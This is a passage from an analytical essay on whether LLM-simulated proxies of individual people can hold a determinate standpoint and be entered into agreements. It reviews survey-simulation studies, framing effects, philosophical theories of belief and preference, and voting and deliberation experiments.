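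The proxies' deviations from the item mean correlated at about 0.23 with people's real deviations, compared with 0.61 between people's own first and second answers. The proxies therefore explained about 5.3% of the variance (0.23 squared). Of the remaining 94.7%, 55.9 points were stable and 38.8 points were noise, so human inconsistency accounts for about 41% of the unexplained variance.

The proxies' predictions did contain some information specific to each participant. In a second dataset, the 19-study megastudy by Peng and colleagues, the predictions explained 4.44% of the variance. When the researchers randomly reassigned them to other participants 10,000 times, this share never exceeded 0.04%.

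The results also depended heavily on the topic. The proxies recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about the person's own support for various policies. They recovered under 1% on 29 questions outside that task, many of them from psychology experiments, although people's answers to these contained almost as much of the signal as their answers to the policy questions. Proposed rules are more like the policy questions, so a quarter may be a better guide for agreements than a tenth.

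### Changing the dossier, the model or the training

In the megastudy, a fuller dossier helped but left most of the variance unexplained. The share explained rose from 0.10% with an empty dossier to 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the person's full survey record. None of the other released versions did better, including those that reasoned step by step and those built on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

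Part of the problem may be how models use a dossier. A conventional statistical model fitted to the same survey records explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the megastudy, two to three times as much as the proxies. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, which the proxies never saw. Even 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable 61.2%, so the records probably lacked much of what made people's answers distinctive.

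Fine-tuning the model on human answers made the spread of its answers more human, but the answers matched the individual person less well. In the megastudy, the spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the person-by-item signal that the proxies recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

A test on another collection of experiments suggests that such training doesn't carry over to new questions. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in the 170 studies it was trained on, but 0.7% in 40 others, where GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.8%. A newly drafted rule is like one of those 40 studies, because there are no earlier answers about it to train on.

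Most of the models in these tests are now old, but some newer ones show a similar weakness. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested six models on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Their accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones was mostly below 0.30 for individual questions, and no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

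### Reading the accuracy figures

Even a proxy that captures little about the individual could achieve the two better-known accuracy figures that seem to conflict with this: the 85% claimed for proxies built from interviews and the megastudy's 75%. However, the work behind the 85% figure now includes stronger evidence.

The 85% comes from the first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and proxies given the transcripts answered questions from the General Social Survey. The proxies matched people's answers 85% as often as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

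The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports accuracy before this division. Proxies with the interview transcript chose the person's exact answer 69.4% of the time, and those that also had the person's other survey answers did so 72.8% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the human figure.

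The megastudy by Peng and colleagues compared proxies' answers with those of their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Average accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, was 74.8% for proxies with full dossiers, 74.6% for those with demographic facts alone, 73.4% for those with an empty dossier and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between proxies' and people's answers to a given question averaged only 0.20.

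An example from the megastudy shows how accuracy and correlation can differ. Two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 for both are off by one point each. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but only these correlate with the ratings, because they correctly show which person feels less in control.

The table compares the proxies with predictions that ignore the individual. The megastudy figures differ slightly from those above because they cover 133 outcomes and use the proxies' best setting.

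| Test | Proxy with fullest dossier | Same answer for everyone | Person's own repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Twin-2K-500, mostly partial credit | 72.7% | 75.6% (item mean) | 81.6% |
| Megastudy, partial credit | 75.8% | 76.9% (item mean) | Not measured |

In Twin-2K-500, the proxies score 89% after dividing by people's own consistency, while the item mean scores 93%. This comparison is a little unfair to the proxies, because calculating an item mean requires other people's answers to the same question, so someone with no survey about a new rule can't use it.

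A proxy can also match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone accepts a rule on 90% of occasions. Two of their answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a proxy that always accepts matches them 90% of the time. Dividing the proxy's accuracy by the person's consistency can therefore give an imperfect proxy a score of 100% or more.

Park and colleagues' current results are still much better than the others. Their best proxies closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency. On questions with ordered answers, the proxies' correlation with people was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. The researchers compared each proxy with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Proxies with only demographic facts agreed with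 the generic simulation more often than with the person, by 75% to 61%. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person more often, by 73% to 64%. In the megastudy, by contrast, even the full proxies were closer to the model with an empty dossier than to the people they simulated.

A newer model may explain some of the difference, but the match between dossier and questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey covers work, family, religion and politics, and a long interview about someone's life is likely to cover them too. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The megastudy's dossiers held personality tests and economic choices, but its questions were often about other things. The contrast between policy questions and other questions in Twin-2K-500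 fits this explanation. If an interview never touches on AI assistants or privacy, the scientist's proxy may perform more like the simulations in the megastudy.

Proxies that predicted opinions well also did not predict behaviour well. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money that involved sharing, trust and cooperation. Proxies given participants' interviews and survey answers missed their choices by an average of 29% of the scale, compared with 27% for proxies given only demographic facts and 28% for predicting the average choice. When participants repeated the games, their own choices differed from their original ones by 21%. These games are closer to bargaining than an opinion survey is, so a proxy that reports someone's views accurately may still misjudge what they would concede.

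### When the dossier determines too much

Noise in people's own answers can account for some of a proxy's errors, but a proxy's answers can also vary too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* calls this over-determination, meaning that a profile determines the simulated answer far more strongly than it determines the answers of people who fit it.

Each of the study's dossiers held 31 facts about a European respondent, including 21 ratings of personal values. The researchers measured how much of the variation in people's and proxies' answers to 15 questions those facts could predict. On a scale where the total variance of the human answers is 1, the facts predicted a variance of 0.19 among people, 0.62 among proxies on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 among proxies on GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, the predicted variance was 0.23 among people and 1.22 among proxies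 on both models, so the facts predicted more variance among proxies than there was in total among people.

Survey noise could make people look less predictable than they are, but it would have to be extreme to explain this gap. If half of the variance in people's answers were noise, the profile would account for 38% of the rest, compared with 88% for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. The two percentages would be equal only if more than three-quarters of the variance in a typical human answer were noise.

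An over-determined proxy can still be fairly accurate. Suppose 100 scientists have identical dossiers, and 65 of them would accept the rule about protected files. A proxy that accepted at random 65% of the time would reproduce this variation, but it would match the scientist's own answer only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A proxy that always accepted would match 65% of the time. The second proxy is therefore more accurate, although it misrepresents the same 35 people every time, and repeating the question or averaging its answers would not reveal the error.

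GPT-5-mini behaved somewhat like the second proxy. When the researchers asked it each question three times, its retest reliability averaged 0.83, but its answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the people it represented. Some of its consistency came from giving nearly everyone the same answer. For example, it described 89% of its respondents as "quite interested" in politics, an answer that 33% of the real people chose.

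Removing information changed which facts the model relied on. For each question, the researchers withheld the three most influential facts from 1,000 dossiers. On life satisfaction, these were household income, health and main activity. The share of variance the profile explained fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.23 when the facts were deleted and to 0.22 when they were marked "not recorded". The remaining facts then accounted for about a quarter more variance than before. If the scientist's interview doesn't cover privacy, her proxy may similarly base its answer on her age or her respect for rules, without any sign that the answer is a guess.

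The proxies' answers were also too closely correlated with one another. By one measure, people's answers to the 15 questions contained nearly ten independent patterns, while the proxies' contained about five. Kumagae and Kaneko found a related problem when they compared whole sets of answers. Correcting each question's totals to match the human ones brought the simulated respondents closer to real ones, but a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions still did better. A proxy's answers may each be plausible but fit together more neatly than the person's own.

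### Stability and accuracy together

Suppose the scientist would reject the rule about protected files every time, however someone worded it. Her proxy could then behave in four ways:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | It rejects the rule every time. | It accepts the rule every time, because people with her profile usually do. |
| Unstable | It rejects the rule in 80% of runs, so its usual answer is right but one answer in five is wrong. | It accepts the rule in 60% of runs, so its usual answer is wrong too. |

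The best proxies in Park and colleagues' study come closest to being both stable and accurate, at least for survey opinions. Correcting their correlation of 0.64 for people's inconsistency alone gives 0.64/√0.76, or about 0.73. Correcting for the proxies' inconsistency as well raises it only to 0.74, so the proxies' answers must have varied little between runs. The study did not report whether rewording changed the answers. GPT-5-mini in the over-determination study is the clearest example of a stable but inaccurate proxy.

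A tester can distinguish the top row from the bottom by repeating and rewording the question, but needs the person's own answers to distinguish the columns, preferably answers to questions close to the proposed rule.

The table would change if the scientist were undecided. A proxy that always rejected the rule would overstate her opposition, while one that accepted it in half its runs could be accurate. But a model with no information about her views might also accept it half the time. The tester would have to ask the scientist more than once to tell an accurate proxy from an uninformed one.

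## Whether an unstable simulation has a determinate standpoint

Comparing a proxy with a person assumes that both have a position, which is doubtful when the proxy's answer depends on how the question is framed. In the 80-run example, the scientist's proxy usually accepted the rule about protected files under three wordings and usually rejected it under wording C. The proxy may therefore have no position that someone drafting an agreement could record.

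A standpoint is *determinate* if there is a fact about it that doesn't depend on how the question is asked. A person's height is determinate in this sense, even if several bent rulers give different readings. Different wordings of a prompt might likewise distort a position that exists anyway, or there might be no underlying position.

There are at least five possible answers to whether an unstable proxy has a determinate standpoint. The proxy may have no standpoint. Its standpoint may be the distribution of its answers, whatever stays the same in them under every framing, or the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole. Or it may not need a standpoint of its own, because it is meant to measure the scientist's.

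### One draw from many characters

The argument that there is no standpoint comes from the twenty questions game described earlier. A human player picks an object at the start and answers every question about that object. A chatbot never picks one, so its answers only have to be consistent with one another.

Shanahan and colleagues think a model plays characters in the same way. They compare it to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, and describe its state as a "superposition", meaning a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. They also deny that a model has an authentic voice behind these characters. On this view, some of the characters that fit the scientist's interview would accept the rule and others would reject it, and sampling picks one. Later answers in the same conversation tend to fit that choice, so the standpoint can seem to have been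 there from the beginning.

Shanahan and colleagues mention that the game is easy to fix by having the chatbot write down an object in hidden notes before the questions start. A proxy could similarly write a statement of the scientist's principles before it sees any proposals, and the software could add this statement to the dossier. The recorded position would then be determinate. Although any object will do in the game, the proxy needs the scientist's own principles, and writing down a randomly drawn statement doesn't make it any more likely to express them.

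This argument applies mainly to base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Some assistants give much more concentrated answers, and GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as consistent as real people in the ten-day comparison. Also, even if a proxy has no single character behind it and so lacks a complete standpoint, it can still have definite stances on some rules. If the only objects that still fit are a piano, a cello and a harp, the chatbot has no particular object in mind, but it will name a musical instrument. Similarly, if every character who fits the interview would reject a rule that lets anyone read anyone's files, the proxy's stance on that rule is settled.

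### The distribution of answers

Another option is to treat the spread of answers as the standpoint. The scientist's proxy would then have the position "accepts in 75% of runs". This keeps information that a single answer would lose, and other researchers can check the percentage.

Each party to an agreement has to accept or reject it, but a distribution is neither an acceptance nor a rejection. The 75% could reflect mild, inconsistent support, or it could mean that three-quarters of the characters who fit the interview strongly support the rule and the rest strongly oppose it. A small amendment might satisfy a mild supporter but probably not a firm opponent.

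Counting the majority answer as the stance creates a further problem when there are several rules. Suppose the proxy accepts only the file rule in 40% of runs, only a calendar rule in another 40%, and both in the remaining 20%. It accepts each rule in 60% of runs, so its stance would be counted as accepting both, although it accepts both in only 20% of runs.

The distribution also depends on the mix of wordings, as any average over them does. In the 80-run example, C made up a quarter of the runs only because the researcher used each wording equally often, and nothing about the scientist or the model determines the right mix.

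A researcher can avoid this choice by reporting a separate acceptance rate for each frame. That describes the proxy's behaviour fully, but it leaves the drafter with a table of rates and no position to record.

### What survives every frame

Economists face a similar problem with people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted to judge which options are better for such a person without guessing at hidden "true" preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an "ancillary condition". Much like a frame, an ancillary condition may affect the choice but shouldn't affect an outsider's evaluation of the options. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.

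An option x is then *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

In other words, the person never chooses y when they could have x. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y, the relation doesn't rank the two.

This relation never cycles, however erratic the choices are. Suppose that a were unambiguously chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. Someone offered all three could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. They would have to choose nothing, but the theory assumes that people always choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a person's choices makes fewer distinctions than P\*.

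Their theory has no probabilities, so a researcher who applies it to the 80 runs has to decide whether an occasional answer shows that the proxy is "willing" to give it. The result depends on that decision and on whether wording C belongs in the test:

| | Every answer counts | Only the majority answer for each wording and order counts |
|---|---|---|
| All four wordings | Nothing survives | Nothing survives |
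| Without wording C | Nothing survives | "Accept" survives |

Counting every answer makes the test stricter the longer it runs. A proxy that gives an odd answer 1% of the time has a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 80 runs. Counting only majority answers avoids this, but wording C still prevents a result.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but they want an explicit justification for doing so. They also warn that inconsistency across all conceivable situations might make choices almost useless as a guide. A researcher can't exclude wording C just because the scientist's proxy gives an inconvenient answer under it. The researcher could ask the proxy, under each wording, which acts the rule permits. Listing the wrong acts under C would be a good reason to exclude it, but if the proxy lists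 the right ones and still rejects the rule, the researcher needs some other reason.

The relation is more useful when there are several proposals to rank. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to *coherent arbitrariness*, in which an irrelevant cue, such as a number someone has just mentioned, affects how a person values things, but their choices are orderly for any given cue. They represent this with the formula U = u(y) + d·v(z), where y and z are amounts of two goods and the cue sets the weight d. Suppose the scientist's proxy scores packages of rules by adding their value for teamwork to d times their value for privacy, and that the wording can move d anywhere between 1 and 3:

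| Package | Teamwork | Privacy | Score if d = 1 | Score if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

K and L both beat M at every weight, so no wording can make M the favourite. K beats L only if d is below 1.5. The proxy therefore has a determinate view that M is the worst package, but not about whether K or L is better.

Even an answer that stays the same under every frame may not be the scientist's. The proxy might give it because most people with her profile would, as GPT-5-mini seemed to do with many of its respondents. Bernheim and Rangel's reason for respecting choices also doesn't apply to proxies. They argue that a person's choices deserve respect simply because they are that person's, whether or not they reveal anything deeper. A proxy's answer isn't the scientist's choice, and it matters only as evidence of what she thinks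 or would choose.

### The best interpretation of the whole pattern

Perhaps we shouldn't look for one answer that stays the same under every prompt and social pressure. People say inconsistent things too, and we still attribute beliefs to them. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief attribution. According to realism, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can only guess at. According to interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on how best to interpret the person.

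In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position between treating beliefs as fictions and treating them as structures in the brain. His main illustration is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Recording every dot takes 900 bits, but saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the full record. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description saves nothing.

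The same test works on the 80 runs. The full record takes 80 bits, one for each answer. The description "the proxy accepts" has 20 exceptions, which take about 62 bits to list. The description "the proxy accepts, except under C" has only 12, which take about 46 bits. Even after adding a few bits to state the number of exceptions and single out C, both descriptions are shorter than the record. The proxy's answers therefore contain a real pattern, but the better description of it mentions the wording, so it can't supply a standpoint that is independent of the wording.

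Dennett notes that we sometimes want to remove noise as well as ignore it, as a copy editor does when correcting misspelt words. The copy editor relies on there being a sentence that the writer meant to write. To correct the proxy by dropping its answers under C as noise, a drafter would need to know what the scientist thinks, which the proxy was supposed to reveal.

#### Between believing and not believing

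Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) argues that believing something means roughly matching a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of things we expect a believer to do, feel and conclude. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when they want a beer, and to be surprised if there isn't any. People can match part of a stereotype and not the rest, and the paper argues that in such cases there is often no hidden fact about whether they hold the belief.

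Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, yet she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she is disposed to act, think and feel, there is nothing more to find out, and the question of whether she believes her son smokes still has no correct yes-or-no answer. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects this theory of belief but accepts that a flat yes or no seems to oversimplify cases like hers.

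In some situations Geraldine is confident that her son smokes marijuana, and in others she is confident that he doesn't. This is different from being 60% sure that he does. A proxy that nearly always accepts a rule under one wording and nearly always rejects it under another is in a similar state, so it would be misleading to average its acceptance rates and call it mildly uncertain. The comparison is limited because Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experiences, and it is disputed whether language models have any.

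His account also helps a tester decide which deviations to ignore. If someone stays silent about the beer because speaking would set off a bomb, their silence isn't evidence that they lack the belief. We excuse a deviation when it has a limited cause and we expect the rest of the pattern to hold. A tester could therefore check whether the proxy's change under C is confined to that sentence. If the proxy starts rejecting related rules whenever the word "permission" appears, the deviation is part of the pattern.

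The best description can also depend on why we ask. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ellen, says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly uses some as masculine. We might say she believes the generalisation if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking. An agreement can't vary its description to suit the purpose, because all parties have to use the same recorded stance in every later dispute.

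#### A test of whether models act as if they had beliefs

Interpretationism implies that if it is useful to say a model has a belief, the belief should help us predict answers we haven't yet seen. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models on three kinds of uncertain factual question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases of each kind, three to elicit an estimate of how likely the event was and 13 to elicit a decision that depended on it.

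They assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt j, their formula was

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where the logit is the log-odds and βⱼ is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models did much less well. For the best models, just asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

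This is good evidence that the concept of belief helps predict how strong models answer factual questions, but their answers could still reverse between wordings. Each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, and so its own threshold for saying yes. Suppose the scientist's proxy gives the file rule an acceptability of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.4 under wording A and 0.7 under C. The proxy will usually accept the rule under A and reject it under C, and the same acceptability explains both answers. The proxy would then have a determinate view of how acceptable the rule is, without there being a fact about whether it accepts the rule.

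Smolin and Wilder found threshold differences like this in weaker models when they presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, as costs for different errors, and as a bet. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference, and a version of the formula with the same α and β for every framing still predicted their decisions well. Such models may have a determinate view about a patient's kidneys. The study didn't test values or simulated people, where there is no correct answer that training could push the model to give under every framing.

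In another experiment, they had two models reason about each case five times and give five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in estimates within a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A belief can thus belong partly to one conversation rather than to the model in general. If proxies work the same way, each run could produce a coherent standpoint for the scientist, but the standpoint could differ between runs.

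A tester could adapt the main experiment by asking the scientist's proxy 16 kinds of question about each of several hundred rules, such as whether she would vote for it, how she would rate it and what she would want in return for accepting it. If one number per rule predicted the answers under every wording with the same thresholds, the proxy would have a determinate standpoint in the interpretationist's sense, though that standpoint might not match the scientist's.

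### The proxy as a measuring instrument

A bathroom scale doesn't have to weigh the same as the person standing on it. Similarly, a proxy may not need a standpoint of its own if its purpose is to measure the scientist's. Its instability is then measurement error. If s is her true rating of the rule on a scale from 0 to 100, then

reading = s + effect of the frame + random noise.

A drafter might naturally treat a proxy this way, because it makes clear that the scientist's own answers are the standard. It also suggests how to correct the proxy's ratings. If wordings like C lower its rating by 20 points on questions she has already answered, a researcher can add 20 points to its rating of the new rule. That works only if the wording has much the same effect on old and new questions, but the direction of order effects, at least, can change with the answer format.

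The equation also assumes that s exists. The scientist may never have thought about AI assistants opening files and, like some of Converse's respondents, may have no fixed opinion on the issue. In that case, she has no settled view of the rule for the proxy's reading to match or miss.

There may still be facts about how she would respond to each wording. She might, for example, accept the rule under wording A and reject it under C, in which case an accurate proxy would have to do the same. To confirm this, a researcher would have to ask her both versions, ideally far enough apart that she didn't just repeat her first answer. The drafter would then have learned that she has no settled position, which is useful to know but can't count as her acceptance of the rule.

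The proxy could instead predict the view she would reach after careful thought. There may not be a single such view either, because her conclusion could depend on which considerations she came across first. If we treat the proxy as an instrument, then her standpoint is the one that matters, but she may not have a determinate standpoint.

### Preferences that people construct as they answer

A defender of proxies might reply that people often lack settled preferences too. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. For example, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. If the scientist also forms her answer only when asked, it seems unfair to demand that her proxy already have one.

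The reply is right that a missing prior answer doesn't disqualify the proxy, since nobody has a stored opinion about every possible rule. But it doesn't show that the proxy can represent the person being simulated. If both construct their answers, the proxy's answer is informative only if the proxy responds to the same considerations as the person, and to about the same extent. Proxies can fail this condition badly, as they did when news messages changed simulated people's ratings much more than real people's.

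Constructed answers also needn't be arbitrary. In coherent arbitrariness, an irrelevant cue affects the overall weighting, but the choices then follow an orderly pattern. Someone who can't say exactly how much privacy is worth may still be sure they prefer an assistant that notifies them to one that doesn't. A faithful proxy would need to reproduce both that order and the uncertainty around it.

### Making up one's mind

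The scientist also differs from her proxy in that she can form a view if she finds she has no settled one. In a 2001 book on self-knowledge, the philosopher Richard Moran argued that people don't normally find out what they think by studying themselves from the outside. When someone asks the scientist whether she accepts the rule, she considers the rule. By reaching a conclusion, she makes up her mind and becomes answerable for that conclusion.

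She could also answer the question by predicting what she will do. She might say that she usually gives in on such matters, so she will probably accept. That would be an informed guess about herself, and she would still have to decide. A proxy built to forecast her answer can supply only predictions like this.

Suppose she learns that she would accept the rule under wording A and reject it under C. She can compare the two wordings, conclude that the lack of permission is what matters to her, and reject the rule. Perhaps she had no determinate position before, but she has one now. The order in which she read the wordings may have influenced her, and she may change her mind next year. Even so, other people can ask for her reasons, rely on what she said, and expect an explanation if she goes back on it.

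A proxy can produce something that looks similar by writing that it has thought the matter over and rejects the rule. Its later answers will tend to agree, because models usually stick to an answer already in the prompt. But the operator can delete the sentence or start a new conversation, and the next run need not agree with the last one. So whoever chooses the wording and decides which record to keep has settled the question for the scientist.

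A company remains bound by a contract after everyone who signed it has left, and the parties could similarly agree to treat a proxy's first recorded answer as final. If the scientist accepted that procedure, the answer would bind her because she had agreed to it, just as people sometimes agree to abide by an arbitrator's decision or a coin toss. But the answer would not show that she held that position before the proxy produced it.

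### Reasons that come with a position

All these answers base a standpoint on what the proxy or the scientist would say. In T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, by contrast, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains. We weigh individuals' objections one by one. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I can't reasonably reject it, whatever I would say if asked.

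In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets having called his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He bases morality on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. A proxy's prediction of the scientist's stance can therefore change with the wording of the prompt while the reasons she has stay the same.

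The reasons that count are *generic*. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) quotes Scanlon's explanation that these are reasons we can see people have because of their situation, described in general terms. When we assess a general principle, we can't know which individuals it will affect, so we can't rely on their particular aims and preferences. A generic reason can support an objection even if only a few people in that position have grounds to raise it.

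The rule about protected files affects anyone who owns such a file. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want both an absence of intrusions into their private lives and justified confidence that none will happen. A rule allowing access without permission could weaken that confidence even if nobody ever used it. File owners also sometimes need a colleague's file urgently, which gives them a reason to want access. Scanlon makes a similar point about principles of aid, where everyone might give or receive it. Since the wordings permit the same acts, these reasons are the same under all of them.

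On this view, the standpoint of a file owner can be determinate even if no prediction of the scientist's answer is. The model's task also becomes easier to check, because it can list the reasons that people in each position have instead of predicting "accept" or "reject". The wording of the prompt may affect the list, but a reader can notice a missing reason and add it. A reader can't do this when a prediction changes from "accept" to "reject" with no reasons given.

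Scanlon concedes that, as far as we can tell, facts about reasons are not fully determinate, in which case some moral questions may have no definite answer. He also describes many principles as schemas that require judgement. Someone else's serious need may justify breaking a promise, for example, but we can't say in advance exactly how serious the need must be. A rule that allows access in emergencies leaves the same kind of question open. This indeterminacy comes from the reasons themselves and would remain however well the proxy worked.

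The main drawback of using generic reasons is that they leave out much of what distinguishes one person from another. In the earlier invented example, the scientist rated the file rule at 20 out of 100 and her colleague rated it at 80. If both own protected files in the same office, they have the same generic reasons, so the assessment leaves out their disagreement, along with most of what a dossier records about their personalities and tastes. Describing their positions in more detail can restore some of this information. "Someone whose files contain confidential interviews" has a stronger objection than "someone who owns files", and a dossier can record that fact without predicting any answer. But the reasons become less generic as the description fits one person more closely.

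*Generic Moral Grounding* uses an example of Scanlon's to show what can go wrong. A mother promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but says nothing, to spare her mother's feelings. People who receive promises generally have an interest in counting on them, but this daughter does not, so it is unclear why other people's interest should bind her mother. Scanlon thinks that if the mother learned the truth, the daughter could not insist on the promise. *Generic Moral Grounding* argues that the promise still holds until the daughter herself releases her mother. A third party's report that the daughter doesn't want the machine would not be enough, because the report might be wrong, or the daughter might have changed her mind or have some other reason to want the promise kept.

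A proxy is in the position of that third party. The paper's own proposal is that people have a *generic interest* in being able to care about what people in their position ordinarily care about, whether or not they themselves do. For the scientist, this would mean an interest in being free to decide who opens her files, even if she has never minded before. The theory accounts for her individuality by leaving that choice to her, and a prediction of her preferences can't replace it. Even if a proxy correctly predicts that she doesn't care who reads her files, she still hasn't given permission.

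## Entering an unstable standpoint into an agreement

Suppose the parties to an agreement have authorised their proxies to negotiate, and the scientist's proxy still accepts the rule about protected files under three wordings but rejects it under the fourth. Someone has to decide what to record as her stance. Some of this instability may be harmless, because the parties might reach the same agreement whichever answer her proxy gives.

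### Judging a representative by the outcome

Jarrett and colleagues base their definition of a good representative on this idea. A proxy is a good representative if, when it takes the person's place, the participants can expect to value the outcome just as much. A tester with several decision procedures in mind scores the proxy by its largest discrepancy across them. They find it too strict to require that a proxy say each thing with the same probability as the person in every situation, because much of what people say doesn't affect the decision. Comparing single replies can also be too lenient, because small errors may compound over several rounds of discussion.

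The scientist's proxy might say "I'd want to know about it" in one run and "nobody should open my files without telling me" in another. If a mediator adds the same notification requirement either way, the difference in phrasing doesn't count against the proxy. Jarrett and colleagues prove that when a procedure ignores some feature of what people say, many proxies besides exact copies meet their standard.

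Whether instability is harmless depends on the procedure. Suppose fourteen of twenty parties firmly support the file rule. In a majority vote, the scientist's proxy could change sides in every run without affecting the result, so the proxy would meet the standard for that vote whatever she thinks. If the rule needs everyone's consent and the other nineteen accept it, the result changes whenever the proxy changes sides.

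The experiment used online discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, who met in groups of three to five to consider questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. The proxies replaced people only at the critique step. Each proxy received its participant's opinion on the question, the draft, and what that participant had written in other discussions. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the critiques of 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462.

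The proxies replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's, and a separate model estimated how strongly each participant would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all with fine-tuned proxies, but it fell significantly without fine-tuning. Another model compared the new statements with the ones based on real critiques. The weakest proxies scored 13% below the best possible result when they replaced one critique and 30% below when they replaced all of them.

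One bad critique probably did little damage because the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. A proxy could therefore pass this test while leaving out an unusual objection. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned proxy raised the same objection, but the smaller one agreed with the draft. If the mediator would have ignored that objection anyway, both proxies would have led to the same outcome.

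No participant rated the revised statements, so the agreement scores are predictions. Jarrett and colleagues say that the strongest test would be whether people endorse the statements themselves, and that they train representatives for simulation rather than to replace people in real decisions.

### Right results from wrong ballots

Matching outcomes on average does not show that any single party was represented. If the scientist opposes a rule and her colleague supports it, two proxies that swap their positions will still produce the right vote count.

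In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) found a large gap of this kind. They simulated more than 50,000 voters, using data from US national elections and from a 2023 vote on how to spend part of the budget of Aarau, a Swiss town. They measured agreement between two ballots, or two results, by taking pairs of options and counting how often both ranked the same option higher. Simulated and real voters agreed 84.5% of the time in the two-way US elections, but only 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote, where residents chose among many projects. In a survey version of that vote, they agreed 28% of the time.

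The collective results matched much better. Under two voting rules designed to represent voters proportionally, the simulated and real results agreed 69.9% of the time on average. Agreement was considerably lower under a rule that funded the most popular projects until the money ran out. A resident's simulated ballot could therefore be almost entirely wrong while the simulated vote still picked the right projects. The models are now old, but individual errors can cancel out in the collective result with any model.

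Majumdar and colleagues also show that the voting method can act as a frame. Across ballot formats, such as approving projects and distributing points among them, people's choices were 97.1% consistent and GPT-4o mini's were 74.3% consistent. A drafter who switches from approval to points may therefore change the preferences the proxies express.

### Twenty proxies under two voting rules

In a hypothetical example, twenty proxies vote on a principle, and each accepts it with probability 0.95. If their answers vary independently, all twenty accept in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰), and a majority accepts in virtually every run.

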